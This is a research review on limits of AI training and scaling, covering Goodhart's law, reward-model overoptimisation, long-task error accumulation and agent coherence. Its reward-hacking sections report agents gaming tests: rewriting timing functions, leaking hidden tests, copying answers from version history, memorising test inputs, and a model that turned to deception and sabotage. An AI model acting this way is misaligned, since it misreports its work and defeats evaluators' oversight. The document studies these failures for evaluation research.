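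Neumann and Gros trace the difference to which positions come up most often. In Connect Four, players fill the board, and games end in a huge variety of positions. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, so different games often end in the same few simple positions, which then make up much of the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks but predicted the openings worse, because they had learned the openings early in training and later forgot them. The gain on endings was worth less than the loss on openings, because AlphaZero also searches through possible moves, and search can handle a simple ending without much help from the network.

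The explanation fits well but is incomplete, because removing all the late positions from training didn't fix the problem. Oware networks trained with different settings kept improving to higher levels of play, so the problem wasn't that the networks had already reached perfect play.

### Recipe or limit?

A larger network can do anything a smaller one can. Liew and Kato relied on this when they widened their models, choosing the new weights so that the larger model at first behaved exactly like the smaller one. So if a larger model does worse, size alone can't be the cause, and training must have led it to worse weights than it could have had. A developer who has trained a model for too long can go back to an earlier saved version. Neither kind of degradation is a limit on what scale can achieve, although an earlier version may be better at one task and worse at another.

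Recipe failures can still delay progress. Some don't appear in small trials. The chemistry model's spikes never occurred in networks with fewer than ten layers, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes fatal spikes that come only after prolonged training. A company can try dozens of recipes on a small model but may be able to afford only one full-sized run.

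## What happens when a measure is optimised too hard?

Training can raise a model's score and still make the model less useful if the score is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law describes this risk. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy.

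An answer can score highly because it is good or because the measure overrates it. The measure's errors mostly cancel out across ordinary answers, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because being overrated helps an answer get there. Searching harder for a high score therefore selects answers with larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal and progress plateaus, from a strong one, in which it does harm and performance degrades.

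### Noise, extremes and gaming

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms, of which three matter most here.

Noise is the mildest problem with optimising a proxy measure. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but quality still rises with the score on average.

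Quality can fall when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal agree. For example, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) may learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better. Training another model to maximise that score then produces answers far longer than any of those examples, and at that length, adding more only makes them worse.

An agent that games a measure deliberately looks for a fault instead of depending on one turning up by chance. It might edit the scoring program or find the file with the answers. The fourth mechanism, in which a feature correlates with quality without causing it, has much the same effect as noise.

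### Measuring the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far quality rises before it falls. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

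They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The sum runs over all possible answers x. P(x) is the chance that the optimised model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the chance that the original model does. The KL divergence is zero if these chances are the same for every answer. If the original model chose evenly between two answers and the optimised model picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the optimised model always picks that one, it is 0.69.

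Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted two curves to the gain in gold score, R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy rates highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. In both formulas α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

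| Answers generated (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gain is gone at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. Nobody will generate that many answers to one question, so the decline is a minor concern with these constants. The curve is also very flat near its peak, and 100 answers already give 94% of the best possible gain.

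RL can move further from the original model because each update starts from the last one. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its curve peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. But distances are not directly comparable between the two methods. RL moved much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, and it reached a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They also found that β shrank steadily as the proxy reward model grew, so the peak came later and was higher. In the example above, halving β to 0.1 moves the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and doubles the gain there. Enlarging the model being optimised, from 1.2 to 6 billion weights, hardly moved the peak. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence, but it suggests that the decline depended mainly on the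 quality of the proxy.

The gold model is also a stand-in. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its first ten answers included "a sponge", which the proxy chose. From a hundred answers, the proxy chose a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Single questions are noisier than the averages behind the curves, but the experiment cannot detect mistakes in the gold model.

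The decline also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

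√min(K, ln M),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. This is a ceiling on one input, and more data raises it, though slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √ln M by only 40%. The square root beat a plain logarithm for their two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise, but not for the smallest proxy. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns to preference data.

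### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often subtract a penalty from a model's reward, proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the model from straying too far from its original version. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this protects quality depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. Errors are light-tailed if extreme ones become exponentially rare, as on a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if extreme ones thin out more slowly, as large gains and losses do on financial markets.

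Suppose the proxy's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the average score by 1 through errors alone requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5, and raising it by 100 requires at least 5,000, so the KL penalty discourages this kind of exploitation.

Now suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If a model gave an answer with an error above 10,000 once in every 10,000 answers and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. If those errors were above a million instead, the average would rise by at least 100, with a divergence of only about 0.003. In both cases the penalty would be almost nothing, and quality would be no better than at the start.

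Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. But an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee eventual harm. They also proved that relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

The catastrophic result shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that they mostly looked light-tailed, although the search covered only a minute fraction of possible texts. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors in that case depended on the quality of the answer. For instance, if a proxy badly misjudges middling answers but judges all others correctly, middling answers can get the highest scores even when the errors are light-tailed.

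A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules out enormous scoring errors. But it can also remove a trading agent's incentive to keep losses from growing past the bound. It doesn't prevent gaming either, because a faked pass earns the same reward as a real one.

### Is it the same as overfitting?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2022 that overfitting is an example of optimising a measure too hard. A model's performance on its training examples is a proxy for its performance on new ones. Training at first improves both, then only the proxy, and eventually makes performance on new examples worse. He expects the same wherever people become very efficient at pursuing a proxy, as when schools teach to the test. He suggests borrowing remedies from machine learning, such as adding noise, penalising extreme solutions and stopping early.

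Gao and colleagues agree that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, and more data helped in their experiments, as it does with overfitting. But training examples are usually a sample of what the model is meant to learn, so collecting more of them closes the gap between the measure and the goal. A million more user ratings won't help if users reward flattery. A capable agent may also be searching a scoring program for weaknesses, a problem that a set of examples doesn't have.

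The analogy is least reliable for predicting the effect of greater ability. In Sohl-Dickstein's demonstration with ten data points, a model with ten weights can fit the points only by swinging wildly between them, while one with 10,000 weights passes through them smoothly. One of his remedies is therefore to make the model much larger, but giving an agent more ability to exploit a faulty test could make the problem worse. His general claim that optimising a proxy very effectively makes the goal worse is also too strong, since it fails when the proxy's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise.

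### Reward hacking in leading models

A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that in April 2025 METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of o3's test attempts. In one timed task, o3 replaced the functions that measured time, so that its program appeared to run extremely fast.

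METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but METR considered neither figure robust. METR added that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

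RL could plausibly teach models to cheat, because it rewards whatever passes the check. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on a test of tool use. DeepSeek-V3 exploited faults in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, which had further RL, did so in 13.9%. The survey describes the evidence from this one pair as only suggestive. Models can also score well on the same test without cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and both succeeded on more than 85% of the tasks.

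### Do more capable models cheat more?

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts at several benchmarks. They counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had found the correct solution in the project's version history.

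The trend then reversed. Claude Fable 5.1 had violations on 11% of the tasks it passed, and GPT-6 Astra on none. The exact figures deserve little weight because the models ran under different conditions and one bad attempt was enough to count a task as a violation. But the reversal is too large to ignore, and ability alone could explain it only if both companies' newer models were less capable than their predecessors.

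Other tests also don't show cheating rising steadily with ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks with explicit rules and found no clear link between capability and cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench puts a file containing a finished answer in each task, without forbidding its use. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from October 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* covers a later comparison by the security company Gray Swan.

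| Test | Lowest cheating rate | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, hacking tasks | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These rates depend on the task as well as the model. Astra used the planted answers 48% of the time in CheatBench's first results, reported in 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, although Luo and colleagues had found no violations by it. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of games and in every complex report. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that a model's hacking in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

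More capable models can exploit flaws that weaker ones would never find, but training strongly affects whether they do. The recent drop may therefore reflect better training, but it may also reflect better concealment. Before the drop, METR warned that if later models showed far fewer overt faults, they might have learned to evade detection.

### What helps

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, a KL penalty mostly just ended the improvement sooner and did not raise the quality reached at any given distance from the starting model. To stop at the right point, a developer needs an independent check on quality, such as fresh human ratings. Where the peak is as flat as in the best-of-n example, stopping somewhat early loses little quality.

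A better proxy moves the peak, but adding preference data has diminishing returns. Using several reward models and accepting only answers that all of them rate highly can also help, though this reduces independent errors much more than shared ones. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate it only 0.1% of the time. If they were trained on the same biased ratings, the figure could be close to 10%.

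A developer can also collect new ratings as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the gain if the constants in the RL curve stay the same. In the RL example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.7, the old peak, from 1.4 to 3.2. They hadn't tested this, and the formula must fail for very large k.

Replacing a reward model with automatic checks still leaves any faults in the checks themselves. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests for single features and kept back tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models, but its 90th percentile grew by 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. More search didn't reliably close the gap. One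 agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A gap doesn't always mean that an agent cheated, because a genuine but unfinished program also fails the hidden tests. Hidden tests are a good safeguard until people start using the results to select models.

Repairing a test is harder than blocking the trick that exposed its flaw. After one of Luo and colleagues' three repairs, the same hidden information was still available another way. They had to run new attempts after each repair to find out whether it had worked, and none of the attempts against the final versions succeeded.

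Reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat at programming and then began to deceive and sabotage. Strict warnings against cheating increased the deception and sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced them, but did not stop the cheating itself.

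### Lost ability or misdirected ability

Best-of-n sampling can lower the quality of the chosen answers without reducing the model's ability, because it doesn't change the weights. If the chosen answers get worse at n = 60,000, the model has still generated better ones, but the proxy scored them lower. RL does change the weights, so a decline after RL could mean that the model can no longer give good answers or only that it no longer tends to give them.

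Removing the shortcut shows whether a model that reward hacks can still do the task. Luo and colleagues' comparison of Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, gives a rough answer. Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the tasks it passed. Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 of those without a confirmed violation, which suggests that Fable 5 may have been able to do many of them honestly. Fable 5.1 never passed 12 others, so Fable 5's passes on those tasks may not have reflected the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

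## Do errors accumulate on long tasks?

An agent may be able to do every step of a job and still fail at the whole if the job is long enough. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of an argument that this problem is built into language models. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun had the tokens of an answer in mind, but the same formula applies to the actions of an agent.

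The argument assumes that steps fail independently, that the failure rate e stays constant, and that a single failure ruins the task because the model never recovers. Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula only describes how one model performs as tasks get longer. A better model may have a lower e, so the argument doesn't establish a ceiling on what scaling can achieve.

### What a little more accuracy buys

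| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a one-step test, but lets it finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The task length a model completes half the time is about 0.69/e steps, where e is its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

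The formula also shows that the error rate must already be very low. Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and reaches the right answer 80% of the time. If one token in a thousand were a fatal mistake, it would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. To succeed 80% of the time, it can make a fatal mistake only about once in 45,000 tokens. Either the model very rarely makes mistakes that could ruin the answer, or it corrects most of them.

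### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then declines with task length t in the way a radioactive substance decays:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Only the total time matters, so an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

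The model also predicts horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), while the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does if horizons double every seven months, and about two years after if they double every four months.

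METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Marcus is less willing to assume this, and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable constant. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

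### Longer tasks or harder ones?

Measured ratios between the two horizons are lower than the half-life model predicts.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 0.19 |

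The first three models were tested on METR's older set of tasks. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The two most recent ratios are uncertain. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and the model's 50% horizon has the wide interval mentioned earlier. Sources differ on the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's figure of four hours would allow a ratio of up to 0.25.

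A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means that the success rate starts to fall on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, then declines slowly. This happens when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is about 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 11, a ratio of 0.18. On two-hour tasks the agent succeeds 44% of the time, where a single half-life of 59 minutes would give 24%. It fails nearly all the hard ones but still completes most of the easy ones.

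Repeated attempts suggest that such differences are large. GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six independent attempts would have agreed only 3% of the time. The steps of a task may still fail at random, but for most tasks of this length the result depends more on which task it is than on luck.

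Success may fall on longer tasks without errors accumulating. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. A ten-hour task is harder than a one-hour task, but not necessarily because it has ten times as many chances for error. In the simplest version, the odds of success are h/t, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length. Doubling the length therefore halves the odds, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. According to the reply, this model fits the data about as well as the half-life model does.

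OpenAI's internal records allow a rough comparison of the two. The success rates given earlier for its agents on two- to four-hour research tasks predict their success rates on tasks about twice as long.

| | Success on 2–4 hours | Predicted for 4–8 hours: half-life | Predicted for 4–8 hours: rating | Actual, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 30% | 35% |

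Success falls with task length much more slowly than a single half-life predicts. The rating model does better, matching the March result and falling somewhat short of October's. But the longer jobs at OpenAI may differ in kind from the shorter ones, so we can't tell from these figures why the decline is slow. Still, extrapolating from short tasks by compounding a fixed error rate would have been too pessimistic.

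### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, endorses a more flexible curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk of failure falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because their risk of failure was lower throughout, while k hardly changed.

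With a 50% horizon of one hour, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises predicted success on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%, but shortens the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3. The new curve therefore predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better still, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

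The risk of failure may not actually fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the curve, provided the rates differ between tasks, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above. Rising risk within each task could also produce the same curve, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show whether risk rises, falls or stays constant within tasks.

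Repeated attempts provide another way to tell whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a comparable two-hour task once. If the risk falls, the two-hour task is easier, because its second hour is less risky than its first. Zhao estimated that for a typical leading model, two successes on a task were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this estimate means the risk rises as the task goes on, as it would if errors built up.

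The estimate is fragile. It assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one. When Zhao kept only the tasks in METR's newer set that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clearly rising risk. The estimate could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. Zhao is the sole author of this preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The preprint gives good reason to doubt that the risk falls, but only weak evidence that it rises. To find out whether it rises, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths.

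### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that. A model may fail a long task because it can't make a plan, doesn't know a fact or makes mistakes while carrying out the plan. To isolate mistakes in execution, they supplied the plan and the knowledge. The model had a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

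Each turn was as easy as the one before, yet accuracy per turn declined as the run went on. Some of the decline came from the growing length of the text. The researchers also varied the number of wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn, but size alone didn't remove the effect of past errors. Letting the model reason before each answer greatly reduced that effect.

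This contradicts the assumptions that errors are independent and that the failure rate is constant, in a way that makes long tasks harder. If a single error ruins the task, though, its effect on later steps doesn't matter, because the task has already failed. The effect matters when mistakes can still be corrected, because an early error that makes others more likely creates more work than its own repair.

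The third premise, that models never recover, is the weakest. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting harm, and the agent can complete tasks ten times longer than one that repairs nothing. Agents that write software get many chances to catch mistakes, because a crash or a failed test shows that something is wrong.

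Agents have got better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 attempts by a newer model. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had failed, while the newer model was markedly better at adapting after a mistake. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, where mistakes are hardest to notice. The sample is small and comes from early 2025 or before, but it is direct evidence that agents' ability to recover can improve.

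People may be better than AI models at correcting their mistakes. In METR's data, as Ord points out, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because they corrected earlier mistakes, but the same curve would appear if some people were much more able than others, just as it does with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

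### Running a shop for months

Some tests give an agent one continuous job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, so a failure over a long run is more likely to come from losing track of the task than from the difficulty of any one decision.

The best models in the first tests made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down. An agent might misread a delivery date or forget an order, then get stuck in a loop of irrelevant actions, and it rarely recovered. The breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up.

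These failures don't fit the compounding formula well. A late delivery loses a shop some sales, but a competent manager would make up the loss the next week. The damage came from how the agent responded to a mistake, which is closer to what Sinha and colleagues found than to LeCun's model of independent steps.

Later tests are longer and more complicated. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version has several agents compete, each running one machine. Other benchmarks simulate a supermarket or a group of online stores that share a warehouse. Most of them score an agent mainly by the money it makes, but a higher balance could come from better prices as easily as from fewer breakdowns. *AutoVend* similarly argues that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and it also tracks how performance changes over time. To measure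 recovery, a test would have to record each mistake and whether the agent corrected it.

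## Do more capable systems behave less coherently?

The Vending-Bench agents that broke down lost track of any goal, and didn't seem to be pursuing a rival one. Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour fits less well with one consistent set of goals. He was answering a common fear that advanced AI will pursue a slightly wrong goal with great skill, which assumes that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent. He pointed out that people are the cleverest animals but often sabotage their own plans.

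He tested the idea with 14 volunteers who had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

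The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Critics also objected that the question combined two issues, whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing, but a large company may pursue many aims efficiently. The list of institutions could also be misleading, because if institutions become famous by being either clever or well organised, the clever ones on a list of famous institutions will tend to be less organised, even if the two traits are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that people may see incoherence in plans they don't understand.

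### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

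For programming tasks, each automatic test was scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model passes a test on a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
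| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and has the smallest variance, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. With many tests of equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would pass if it retried a test it had just failed. For example, a model that always passes the same 90 of 100 tests and always fails the other ten has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test nine times in ten has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 90%.

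Critics complained that the name was misleading, because a model that rarely makes mistakes can still have high error-incoherence, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has none. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but replied that the ratio is meant to describe what the remaining failures look like. If they are inconsistent, a model that misbehaves is less likely to keep pursuing the same wrong aim over time or across copies, unless its training rewarded that aim. Hägele and colleagues revised their account after the criticism, and now stress that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not how common they are.

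### Longer reasoning and scattered mistakes

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions from GPQA and MMLU, programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes both chance and sensitivity to the prompt.

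Errors were more incoherent on questions that models reasoned about for longer, or where agents took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

Errors might be more incoherent after longer reasoning partly because models reason longer about harder questions, where they make more careless mistakes. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

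Even so, a critic pointed out that the questions could explain why longer attempts have more scattered errors, without the model becoming less coherent. If a short argument can plausibly lead to only one wrong answer, while a long one can lead to three, longer attempts will have more scattered errors whichever model makes them.

Deliberately changing how much a model reasons is a better test of cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long attempt may indicate that a model is struggling, but more reasoning doesn't generally seem to make its errors less consistent.

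The measure may also combine failures that need different remedies. An agent might forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for a fact it needed, or have all the relevant facts and still make a bad choice. One critic suggested repeating the relevant information just before the decision. If the agent then chose correctly, it had probably forgotten that information. If it still failed, the experimenters could give it a way to request more. Error-incoherence can't distinguish these cases because it is calculated only from the final results.

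### What happens in larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with model size, fastest on the hardest questions. Errors on easy questions also became more consistent as models grew. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

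Faulty answer keys might contribute to the result on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every key is right, so when a key is wrong, an excellent model that always gives the correct answer is marked as consistently wrong. As a model makes fewer mistakes of its own, these false errors make up more of its remaining errors.

Results from other model families are mixed. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. One critic noted that error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3, and accused the paper of selective emphasis for highlighting the cases where it rose. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since the survey and an artificial task both linked greater ability to less coherence. He concluded that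 greater ability doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. The results support that modest claim but not the original hypothesis that coherence generally falls as ability rises, because a small survey and an artificial task shouldn't outweigh mixed results from real language models.

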